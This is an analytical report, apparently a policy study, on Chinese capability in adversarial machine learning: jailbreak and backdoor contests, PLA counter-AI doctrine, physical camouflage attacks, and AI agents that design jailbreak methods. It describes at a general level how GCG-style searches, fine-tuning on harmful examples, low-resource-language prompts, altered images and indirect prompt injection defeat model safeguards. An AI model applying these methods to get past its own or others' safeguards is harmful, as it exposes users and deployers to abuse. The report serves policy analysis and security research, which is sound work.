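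The three tracks drew 352, 96 and 63 participants. A team from ÉTS, an engineering school in Montreal, won the untargeted track. A joint team from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Petuum won the targeted and defence tracks. Two Tsinghua teams came second, one in untargeted attack and the other in defence. The attack team included Yinpeng Dong, a member of TSAIL's 2017 team, but it used a new method that improved an altered image by trial and error. TJUMM, a group at Tianjin University, reports that its two entrants came fourth in both attack tracks.

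Tsinghua won no first place here, but it did well under different rules from those in 2017, with a different kind of attack and mostly different people. This shows that its 2017 success did not depend on one trick or one gifted team.

### Contests on language models

By 2023 the main contests had moved from images to language models, and from fooling classifiers to jailbreaks and backdoors. That year's Trojan Detection Challenge had four tracks. A team from Confirm Labs, a small research group, won the backdoor track for the smaller of two models and came second with the larger one, as team members Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*.

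The organisers had planted 1,000 backdoors in each model, secret phrases that each triggered one of 100 harmful outputs. Contestants knew all the outputs and 200 of the phrases, and had to work out the other 800. The leading teams became very good at making the models produce the outputs, and Confirm Labs managed it 97 to 98 percent of the time. But they did it with phrases of their own. On a measure of how closely their phrases matched the planted ones, no team scored above 17 percent, while random guesses scored about 14 to 16.

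The clearest Chinese win on language models came at the 2024 Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS), which mainly American universities organised. Xiang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *CLAS 2024*, describe a backdoor track for which they planted hundreds of backdoors in a model that writes computer code. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences won. VIPL (2025), the academy laboratory that entered the team, reports that it beat the runner-up by 12.1 percent on the contest's core measure, a far bigger margin than Tsinghua's in 2017.

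That measure has the same name, "reverse-engineering attack success rate", as the one on which Confirm Labs scored 97 to 98 percent. In 2023, any phrase that produced the harmful output counted, whether or not it was the planted one. If CLAS calculated the measure the same way, the academy's team was the best at forcing a compromised model to misbehave. That skill is more useful to an attacker than to someone checking a model for hidden backdoors.

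CLAS also had a jailbreak track. In *Transferable Ensemble Black-box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yang and Fu (2024) report winning it as team LlaXa by running two published methods on each request and keeping the better result. The win should not count for either country, because they give no affiliation and their use of both Chinese and American models doesn't show where they are based.

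### Singapore's Global Challenge

The strongest evidence of Chinese skill in jailbreaking comes from a contest that two Singaporean government programmes ran from July to September 2024. It attracted 111 teams from countries including China, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* (2024). Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon both had entrants. Singapore International Cyber Week's *2024 Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (Track 1)* (2024) reports that only 32 of the teams beat the organisers' baseline.

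In the first round, each team wrote a program to generate jailbreaks for 50 kinds of harmful request. The targets were two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7B, and a third that the organisers kept secret. The ten best teams went on to a second round with 35 new requests, which they never saw, and three models, two of them secret. The organisers combined the success rates with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls sharply if an attack does badly on any one model, so a team could not win by specialising in a single target. For example, rates of 80, 20 and 50 percent have an ordinary average of 50 percent but a harmonic mean of 36 percent.

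A team called DeepAttack led both rounds. It scored 0.973 in the first and 0.894 in the second, where the next team had 0.761. Five reviewers then checked the top teams' results by hand, and the average of their scores decided the final order.

| Team | Members' institutions | Second-round score | Reviewers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | Beihang, Anhui University, Qiyuan Laboratory (China) | 0.894 | 0.855 |
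| Safety_LLM_Astar | A*STAR (Singapore) | 0.741 | 0.842 |
| ModelCrackers | Tsinghua (China) | 0.761 | 0.820 |
| ARedTeam | A*STAR (Singapore) | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| suibianwanwan | Chinese Academy of Sciences, RealAI (China) | 0.674 | 0.743 |

Three of the top five teams in Track 1 of the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs were Chinese, and the other two came from A*STAR, Singapore's state research agency. The winners came from Beihang, a Beijing university with close ties to China's defence industry, Anhui University and Qiyuan Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. In *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2024) do not say outright which author belonged to which team, but they list the contestants' institutions in the same order as the teams' reports, and the match is hard to interpret any other way.

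DeepAttack's final lead, 0.855 to 0.842, was about as narrow as TSAIL's in 2017, mostly because of one reviewer. This reviewer gave DeepAttack 0.524, the lowest of their five scores, while the other four reviewers all ranked it first and gave it between 0.914 and 0.952. Without that reviewer, DeepAttack would have averaged 0.937 and the runner-up 0.888. The reviewers evidently disagreed about what counts as a harmful answer.

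DeepAttack built on the automated search that Zou and colleagues had published the year before. The original search succeeded on 46 percent of first-round requests to Llama-2-7b and 24 percent of those to Vicuna-7B. DeepAttack's version reached 96 and 98 percent. Most of the gain came from wording that the team placed around each request, which alone raised the rates to 80 and 86 percent.

More than a few elite groups can do this. In another 2024 contest, at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams tried to make language models reveal a secret that other teams were trying to protect. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers got past every defence at least once. Two teams broke 42 defences each, all except their own, and a third broke 41 (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, *Thanks to everyone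 and congrats to the winners!*, 2024).

### Contests against guarded systems

The targets in Singapore were weak by today's standards. Llama-2-7b was already a year old, and attackers could practise on it in private. A company that sells access to a leading model can add filters, watch for suspicious requests and block users.

A September 2025 contest suggests how much extra layers of protection can matter. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied 217 active players who attempted 11 challenges. About 98 percent completed the introductory task, which had simple safeguards, but only about 34 percent solved the last, which had several layers of defence.

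Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run the largest tests of leading models. In March and April 2025, it held a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people from around the world attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the contest included 22 models from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In Gray Swan's results, attacks succeeded in only 1.5 to 2.5 percent of conversations with the six most resistant models.

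These rates are much lower than DeepAttack's 89 percent, but DeepAttack's figure is the success rate of a finished program, while Gray Swan's rates cover every conversation, including those in which beginners were experimenting. Attackers succeeded against even the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,613 times in about 110,000 conversations. Guarded systems are much harder to attack than the models in Singapore, though a persistent attacker could still succeed in 2025.

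Gray Swan has held more contests since. One tested 13 models against *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) lists models from the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the targets, so Western sponsors now pay people to look for weaknesses in Chinese models too. Further rounds ran until August 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them.

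Gray Swan's leaderboard ranks models, not the countries of the people who attack them, so it can't show whether Chinese attackers do better or worse than others against the best-defended systems. Chinese researchers have stayed active. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a contest in which 86 teams attacked models that handle both images and text, lists two members of the academy's winning CLAS team, Qianqian Xu and Qingming Huang, among its many authors. But the clearest Chinese victories date from 2024 or earlier, and the two from 2024 were in contests where the task was fixed in advance. A Chinese first place against deployed agents would be much stronger evidence that Chinese teams can defeat the systems Western governments and companies now use.

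## Does China's state use this research?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has written at length about how to attack an opponent's AI, and its troops practise deceiving AI-assisted sensors. Universities with defence ties publish attacks on models that find vehicles in photographs and radar images. But there seems to be no public evidence that the PLA has turned one of these academic attacks into a working weapon. A Western restriction would target the Chinese state, so it matters how much of the universities' skill the state can use.

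### Counter-AI doctrine

In February 2020 an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued that China should prepare for future wars by building an advantage in data, computing power and algorithms. By May 2025, according to Defense One, the newspaper's series on "intelligentized" warfare had included an article arguing that the most reliable way to defeat an opponent's AI was to attack all three at once.

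Troops would attack the data by feeding junk or corrupted examples into the opponent's systems, or by changing what its sensors pick up. Coatings and emitters could give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, and even its engine vibration. Troops would attack the algorithms with inputs designed to exploit a model's weak points, for example by sending it on fruitless searches. They would attack the computing power by striking data centres and communication links with weapons or cyberattacks, or by flooding the area with electromagnetic noise so that the opponent's computers waste capacity on it.

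Much of this has little to do with adversarial machine learning. Armies bombed communication centres and disguised vehicles long before neural networks existed. The corrupted examples and specially made inputs do come from the academic field. Defense One describes a 2024 study by PLA researchers that also draws on the field, listing data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks on machine learning models among the ways to disable an opponent's AI without destroying anything. PLA researchers evidently know the literature, but listing these techniques doesn't show that they can make them work.

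Chinese writers are still interested in the subject. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defence University, predicted that "algorithm confrontation" would become more important in warfare in 2026. A People's Daily article from January 2026, as summarised in English by Chinascope, recommends using decoys to make opponents waste their fire. It concludes that AI-enabled electronic warfare is moving from experiment to deployment, but a party newspaper has a strong incentive to say this whether or not it is true.

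### Training with decoys

Defense One also describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy guns and imitation signatures fooled one side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. That side, the Blue Force, appeared to destroy its opponent's artillery but was firing at the decoys, and each shot revealed where its own guns were. It had lost more than half its firing units by the time the exercise stopped. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment also started mixing real and fake targets in its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart.

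These exercises show that the PLA practises deception against forces that rely on AI, but not that it can produce adversarial examples. A decoy gun fools a model because it resembles a gun, and it may fool a person for the same reason. But making something like the altered panda takes machine learning expertise. If most of the PLA's practical counter-AI work consists of decoys, restricting Western machine learning papers would barely affect it.

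Among Chinese companies, JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with moving parts, and Huaqin Technology sells camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures. RealAI, whose staff were on the team that came fifth in Singapore's jailbreak contest, sells a program that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a customer's model. RealAI markets the program for defence, but Defense One points out that such tools also build skill in attacking.

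### Research with military ties

Some of the academic work has obvious military uses. The Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with especially close links to China's defence sector, includes Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beihang, which had members on the winning team in Singapore.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues at Harbin's Shenzhen campus designed paint patterns that stop a model from detecting a vehicle (*CNCA*, 2024). Earlier patterns worked but were so garish that people noticed them. The Harbin team used an image generator to produce more natural ones, in a style the user describes in words. Another vehicle camouflage paper, *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024), has contributors from Northwestern Polytechnical and from a state laboratory for complex control systems.

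Where researchers work is weak evidence of why they do the research. Several Chinese state research funds paid for *RAUCA* (2024), a camouflage attack, but the paper warns of danger to self-driving cars and transport systems and does not mention war. State funding is also normal in Western research, including Zou and colleagues' work on jailbreaks. Still, the ties mean that China's military would know where to find this expertise if it wanted it.

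A paper from a 2022 workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, is openly military. Its only author, Yuwei Chen, lists an affiliation with the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, an aviation research institute in China's state aircraft industry. The paper therefore comes from the defence industry rather than a PLA unit or a university.

Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, considers how adversarial examples could disrupt a "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to checking whether a strike destroyed it. The total time is the sum of the steps:

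*T(total) = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)*

Armies hope AI will shorten several of these steps. Chen argues that adversarial examples would lengthen them again, and that an error in an early step would carry over into later ones.

Chen then ran a commercial wargame in which one side sent F-35 fighters and a reconnaissance drone to attack an airfield. In the second run, the defenders had put adversarial patterns on the airfield's buildings.

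| | Without adversarial examples | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the mission | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Target destroyed | Attack abandoned |

Chen assumed in the wargame that the patterns worked, and didn't test an adversarial example. To represent their effect, Chen lowered a number that controlled how well the drone could identify the target, from 1 in the first run to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The results therefore suggest how much a successful attack might help the defenders, but not whether anyone could carry one out.

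There is better evidence that the state draws on universities for ordinary hacking. CSET found that six Chinese universities had relationships with state-sponsored hacking teams, ranging from recruitment to running operations, and concluded that these links let hackers quickly put research to use in the field. A university with such links could presumably pass on a new attack on AI models in the same way.

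### What the military buys

Contracts link the same institutions to the PLA. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the 15 organisations that won the most were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. According to CSET, the top winners included members of the Seven Sons and affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which also publishes more on adversarial machine learning than any other institution. But the academy is so large that different people may well be doing the defence work and the adversarial machine learning research.

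*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA made to suppliers in the same two years. The PLA asked for systems to recognise targets, see through camouflage, produce and detect deepfakes, find submarines, and jam satellite communications. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

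Probasco and colleagues describe no requests for adversarial attacks on an opponent's AI models among those on targeting, surveillance, communications and cyber operations. The closest requests are for jamming and for deceiving intruders on a computer network. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, found something similar in contracts from 2020, when the PLA was investing more in adaptive radar to jam and blind American sensor networks.

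This is some evidence that the PLA isn't making a large, open effort to buy adversarial attacks. It is weak evidence about secret work, because the PLA publishes these requests to attract companies that don't usually work for it, and probably wouldn't advertise for its most sensitive weapons this way. Probasco and colleagues also can't tell whether any request led to a system that the PLA now uses.

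### Doubts about China's own AI

Chinese officers and engineers worry that their own systems are vulnerable. PLA Daily warned in May 2020 that military algorithms trained on large amounts of data were still fragile if someone poisoned that data.

Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found many similar concerns in 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the articles, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Some writers called specialised attacks the Achilles' heel of AI systems. Others warned that adversarial examples could fool neural networks, that an enemy could contaminate training data, or that false targets and camouflage could deceive China's sensors.

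Several authors thought China would find these problems hard to fix. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train its models on, and they considered its standards for testing military AI inadequate. Most believed the United States was ahead in military AI. They may be wrong, since many had no access to secret programmes and those who did could not discuss them. Still, they were writing for other Chinese specialists and had little reason to invent weaknesses.

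The concerns have also spread beyond technical attacks. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned that models that tell users what they want to hear were a "severe threat" to military operations, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

A military with these worries has a defensive reason to follow the research. The same paper can help it find weaknesses in its own target recognition and in an opponent's, so its interest in the field does not by itself show that it intends to attack.

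### From an image file to a sensor

Most published attacks on image classifiers change pixel values in an image file. An army usually can't access that file, because the enemy's camera creates it and the enemy's computer processes it. The army has to put a pattern on the object in front of the camera. The pattern must still work after printing, in poor light, at a distance and from an unknown angle, and the object must still be practical to use. The army probably doesn't know the enemy's model either, and the enemy may use a second kind of sensor or ask a person to check.

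Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND tested how much these obstacles matter in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, which is now about four years old. They imagined American forces using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy was trying to hide. AI models would screen the data, another system would combine the results, and people would check any detections.

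The attacks worked very well on digital images. A white-box attack cut a simple image classifier's accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent, and a black-box attack cut it to 18 percent. Digital patches added to aerial pictures reduced the detection rates of three other models to almost zero.

The team then printed patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The attacker in this test had complete knowledge of the models. The patches interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet because the pattern was no longer clear on camera. Surveillance aircraft can be much farther away, and the team estimated that a patch might need to be as large as a football field to work at that distance, which is too big for a moving vehicle.

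Video makes hiding harder still. At 30 frames a second, an attack that succeeded on 99 percent of frames would still fail on one frame every 3.3 seconds:

*1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3*

The team thought this would be enough for software to track the vehicle. But the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames show the vehicle from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle could therefore stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

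### Radar and speech

The radar in RAND's scenario, synthetic aperture radar, sends out pulses as it moves and builds an image from the echoes. To alter the image's pixels, an attacker has to change the echoes, either by reflecting the pulses or by transmitting their own signals.

The RAND team simulated putting metal reflectors one foot wide on military vehicles to hide them from an AI model. The model's score for locating and identifying objects fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, but recovered to 56 after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. Reflectors also appear as bright spots, which would draw attention to the vehicles. Transmitters might work better, but the team left them for a specialised study. It added that a good transmitter could deceive people as well as AI, so an attacker would have little reason to design a signal that fooled only AI.

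Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai are now working on this problem. In January 2026, *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to fool radar target recognition by warping the image. In April, the same group acknowledged in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) that existing attacks on radar detection neglected physical constraints. They therefore limited their attack's energy and designed it to match how electronic jammers work. A weak signal that misleads a model without attracting attention could be useful even if a stronger one would also fool people. The group claims "strong potential for physical realization", which is weaker evidence than a test against a real radar would be.

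RAND's speech results were less reassuring. A model that identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time fell to 70 percent under a well-known adversarial attack. Cruder methods did more damage, with added static reducing accuracy to 56 percent and a lower sampling rate reducing it to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. The team also noted that a newer attack had worked through the air 70 to 100 percent of the time in a quiet laboratory, and said attacks on speech systems could be approaching operational use.

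RAND concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic papers imply, and that cheaper and more effective methods often exist. The team failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked. It also found that a defender who discovers an attack can usually retrain the model against it, so each attack may work only once. But one use could be enough at the start of a war, and an attack that hides something is hard to discover because the defender sees nothing unusual.

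The study left out decoys and attacks delivered by hacking, both of which Chinese writers emphasise. Decoys depend little on published machine learning research. Leaving out hacking matters more, because an intruder who can alter image files is not limited by paint or distance, so the attacks that reduced detection to almost zero in RAND's tests become possible again. The team pointed out that such an intruder could also do more destructive things, but a state that wanted to stay unnoticed might prefer small changes to the data.

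Attackers can reach a language model more easily than a radar or an airborne camera. They can type a jailbreak into a chatbot or use indirect prompt injection against an agent, and the model receives the text exactly as they wrote it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had misused its Claude model in a cyber-espionage campaign.

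## Could Chinese researchers have found the same attacks without Western papers?

Chinese researchers could probably have found many of the attacks without Western papers. In 2023, groups that were wholly or partly Chinese reported several of the same weaknesses in chatbots as American groups, sometimes within days. But both sides had been reading the same open literature for years, and the methods behind China's best-known contest wins started in the United States.

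China publishes a large share of the field's papers, but a country can publish a great deal by building quickly on other people's ideas, so that share doesn't show whether Chinese researchers could have found the same attacks without Western papers. The ideal test would be to study a Chinese research community that had never seen those papers, but none exists.

### From Google's attack to Tsinghua's

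The attack with which Tsinghua won the 2017 contest has a short ancestry. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues devised one of the first ways to make adversarial examples for neural networks. Their method searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. It usually succeeded but was slow, and Kurakin and colleagues note that simply rounding the pixel values could sometimes defeat it. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation, the gradient-sign method behind the altered panda:

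*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)*

Here ∇*J*, the gradient, shows how the model's error *J* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the attack uses only the sign of each number in it, plus or minus. Google's iterative version repeats the calculation in small steps of size α:

*x(next) = clip(x(current) + α · sign(∇J))*

The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Tsinghua's team added momentum by changing one term, ∇*J*, in a formula that Google had published just over a year earlier.

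The other ingredients came at least partly from outside the United States. Boris Polyak, a Soviet mathematician, introduced momentum in 1964 to speed up calculations. The idea of attacking several models at once came from a paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Berkeley.

Kurakin and colleagues describe six main white-box attacks on images from 2017 or earlier, all of which came mainly from Google or American universities. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers relied on American ones in the field's early years, but weaker evidence that they had to, since a published method saves time even for someone who could have invented it. Anyone who trains a neural network already calculates gradients, so every machine learning laboratory had the main tool for these attacks. Battista Biggio's group at the University of Cagliari in Italy also used gradients to attack models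 in 2013, independently of Szegedy's group.

### From an American jailbreak to Singapore's contest

DeepAttack, the team that won Singapore's jailbreak contest, extended Zou and colleagues' jailbreak search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG uses gradients to estimate which changes to a string of text would bring a model closer to complying, tries some of them and keeps the best. Jia and colleagues report that GCG worked well on one model but transferred poorly to others, and that DeepAttack set out to fix this with its own version, SI-GCG.

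GCG was a large improvement on search methods published in 2019 and 2020. *Claudini* (2026), a study by researchers in Germany and Britain and at the research programme MATS, gave 33 published methods the same amount of computing and tested how well each could force five models to produce random text. It scored them by *loss*, which measures how far a model is from producing the required output, so lower is better. GCG averaged 4.43, compared with 9.24 for AutoPrompt, the 2020 method. If Zou and colleagues had kept GCG secret, DeepAttack would have had to start from a much weaker method or work out the improvement independently.

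Since then, Chinese researchers have contributed many of the improvements. The strongest published method in *Claudini*'s test on an OpenAI safety model was I-GCG, whose authors include Wangmeng Zuo of Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons universities. Xiaolin Hu, who was on Tsinghua's 2017 team, co-authored another improvement, Faster-GCG. In 2024, Yihao Zhang and Zeming Wei of Peking University added momentum to GCG, much as the Tsinghua team had added it to Google's image attack in 2017.

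Western researchers borrow from Chinese ones too. After the 2017 contest, Sharma's team built on Tsinghua's winning attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites the momentum paper and later work by the same group. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Harvard, Cambridge and Berkeley, follows *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues) in describing what an attacker could know and do. That earlier paper came from two institutions in Singapore and from Tsinghua and Renmin University in Beijing. Tianyu Pang, who co-wrote it, had been on Tsinghua's 2017 team before he moved to Singapore.

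The researchers in these cases used earlier work, but that doesn't mean they needed it. Citation counts don't establish need either, because researchers cite papers they could have done without.

### Findings made at the same time

Near-simultaneous discoveries are better evidence of independence, because a group that publishes within days of another can't have copied the other's work. The table shows three cases from 2023.

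| Finding | American groups | Groups wholly or partly Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| A little extra training can remove a model's safeguards | Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford, 5 October | Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory, with UC Santa Barbara, 4 October |
| Safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data | Brown, October | Alibaba, with universities in Singapore and Hong Kong, October |
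| Altered images can mislead or jailbreak chatbots | Princeton and Stanford, June; Harvard and Berkeley, with Cambridge, September | Tsinghua, 21 September |

Companies often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples for an hour on one processor could make models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. The attack worked on eight open-weight models from five organisations, two of them Chinese, and the models still answered ordinary questions well. All the examples were in English, but the attack also worked in French and Chinese.

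In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did much the same to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They submitted their paper on 5 October. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* noted that the other paper had come out a day earlier with a very similar conclusion. The two papers have no authors in common.

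Only Qi and colleagues, though, attacked a closed commercial model. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken safeguards. If a censor had stopped their paper, readers in China would have missed both results but would still have had the central finding.

*Shadow Alignment* was also partly American. Three of its seven authors worked at UC Santa Barbara, two at Fudan and two at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The team used OpenAI's models to prepare its harmful examples and cited an American paper showing that 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model to follow instructions. That paper was about ordinary training, so a restriction on adversarial machine learning papers probably wouldn't have covered it.

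Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests in English. The rate rose to 79 percent when an attacker could try each request in four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They noted that other groups reported similar findings shortly afterward.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came to the same conclusion that month in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Their team included staff of Alibaba's DAMO Academy in Singapore and of Hupan Lab in Hangzhou, China. When an attacker could choose among three such languages, GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer to 23 percent of requests, compared with about 1 percent in English. This is lower than Yong and colleagues' 79 percent, probably because the tests differed. The two teams used different requests and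 languages, and Yong and colleagues relied on machine translation and human judges, while Deng and colleagues used human translators and had GPT-4 judge the answers. *All Languages Matter* (2023), also from October, tested ten languages and found the same weakness.

Yong's and Deng's teams had no members in common, but both drew on a paper from earlier in 2023, in which Alexander Wei and two colleagues at Berkeley argued that safety training may not cover everything a model has learned to do. Yong and colleagues defended full publication on the grounds that bad actors "will ultimately discover it", but they gave that earlier paper as one of the reasons, so their argument works best when the research an attack builds on is already public.

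**Images.** The June paper, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), showed that one altered image could make an open-weight model obey many kinds of harmful request, including kinds the researchers had not used to create it. Three members of the team later worked on the fine-tuning study. Two other American-led groups, including Zou's, released papers on adversarial jailbreaks shortly afterwards. Bailey and colleagues followed in September with images that could also make a model leak a user's data or answer as if false statements were true. Each type of attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

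In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua (2023) attacked commercial chatbots without access to their parameters. Their altered images made Google's Bard misdescribe a picture 22 percent of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26 percent, and ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu, 86 percent. The American papers reported higher success rates, but mainly on open models, which are easier to attack because researchers can use their parameters.

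Dong's team had three months to read the June paper, so the dates alone don't prove that it worked independently. But three of its members, Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, had long studied how attacks transfer between models. Su and Zhu are in Tsinghua's computer science department, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots*. The team needed little from the American papers to try its established approach on a new kind of product.

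New products seem to have prompted many of these discoveries. OpenAI had recently started letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Google had recently enabled Bard to read images. Researchers in different places noticed the same opportunities for attack at about the same time. Restricting papers would not remove this cause of simultaneous discovery if Chinese researchers could still use the products.

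However, these cases are a seriously biased sample, because they are easy to notice when both sides published. An attack that only one group would ever have found produces no pair of papers to count, and once an attack is published, nobody has a reason to discover it again.

### How often people find the same software flaw twice

Computer security researchers have tried to measure rediscovery directly, to learn whether a government that keeps a software flaw secret for its own hackers can expect others not to find it. Two studies from 2017 reached rather different results.

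*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and other widely used software. It estimated that people had independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, studied about 200 flaws that private owners had kept from the software's makers. In a typical year, someone else found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

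RAND's figure is lower partly because it leaves out cases in which the second finder also kept the flaw secret. An intelligence service would do that, so the true rate was probably higher. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws reported to the makers of heavily studied software, and such flaws may be easier than most to find. Neither study measured how often a particular country finds flaws that another already knows about.

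Both results support secrecy more than the cases from 2023 do. Even at a rediscovery rate of 20 percent a year, four out of five flaws go a full year without anyone else finding them. If attacks on AI models behaved like software flaws, a restriction could keep most new ones from China for at least a year.

The comparison works best for a weakness in one system, such as a pattern that confuses one army's target-recognition model. Few outsiders can examine that model, so finding its weakness might take them even longer than finding one in a public web browser.

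The comparison with software flaws works less well for a general method like GCG. A software flaw is usually a single mistake in one program, and anyone else looking for it has to find that same mistake. A general attack exploits something that many models have in common, so far more people are in a position to notice it. They also don't have to find the same attack, only one that achieves the same result. The leading teams in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, succeeded with their own phrases instead of the planted ones.

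The software rates therefore probably understate how quickly a capable rival would catch up on a general method. Nobody seems to have measured comparable rates for adversarial machine learning, so it isn't possible to say by how much.

### AI agents that design attacks

Since 2025, researchers have also been able to hand part of the search to AI agents. In *Claudini*, an agent started with a library of more than 30 published attack methods and their scores. It wrote a new method, tested it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds. The agent designed programs that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing the jailbreaks itself.

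The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. In one experiment, it attacked an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent's best method got past the screening on 80 percent of dangerous requests that the agent had not seen during development, compared with 48 percent for the best published method.

In another experiment, the agent developed methods on three small models, using only random text. The researchers then tried these methods on a much larger model that Meta had trained to resist indirect prompt injection. The best one succeeded every time, while the best published method succeeded 82 percent of the time after automatic tuning.

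The researchers also ran the random-text task with other agents, including two open-weight Chinese models (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1). The table gives each agent's loss on texts it had not seen, where lower is better.

| Agent or method | Loss on unseen texts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Chinese, open-weight) | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 |
| Best published method, automatically tuned | 2.45 |
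| GLM-5.1 (Chinese, open-weight) | 3.64 |
| Best published method, untuned | 4.02 |

Kimi and Claude performed about equally well; the difference between them was much smaller than the variation between texts. They arrived separately at the same basic idea. On a smaller version of Meta's model, Kimi's method succeeded 92 percent of the time and Claude's 84 percent. GLM-5.1 did much worse, so not every strong Chinese model can do this.

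A Chinese laboratory could therefore automate this kind of research without a Western agent. It could run Kimi on its own computers, where no American company could see or stop the work. Computing power isn't much of an obstacle either, because each attempt at the random-text task was limited to 10¹⁷ operations, which a leading AI chip can complete in minutes.

But these agents relied heavily on published research. They made most of their progress by combining existing methods and adjusting the settings, and new ideas were rare. One of Claude's two best methods against the OpenAI model combined Peking University's momentum attack with another published method. People also win contests by combining published methods. Before further refinements, Yang and Fu's combination of two such methods scored 0.886 on one model, while the two methods scored 0.845 and 0.696 on their own.

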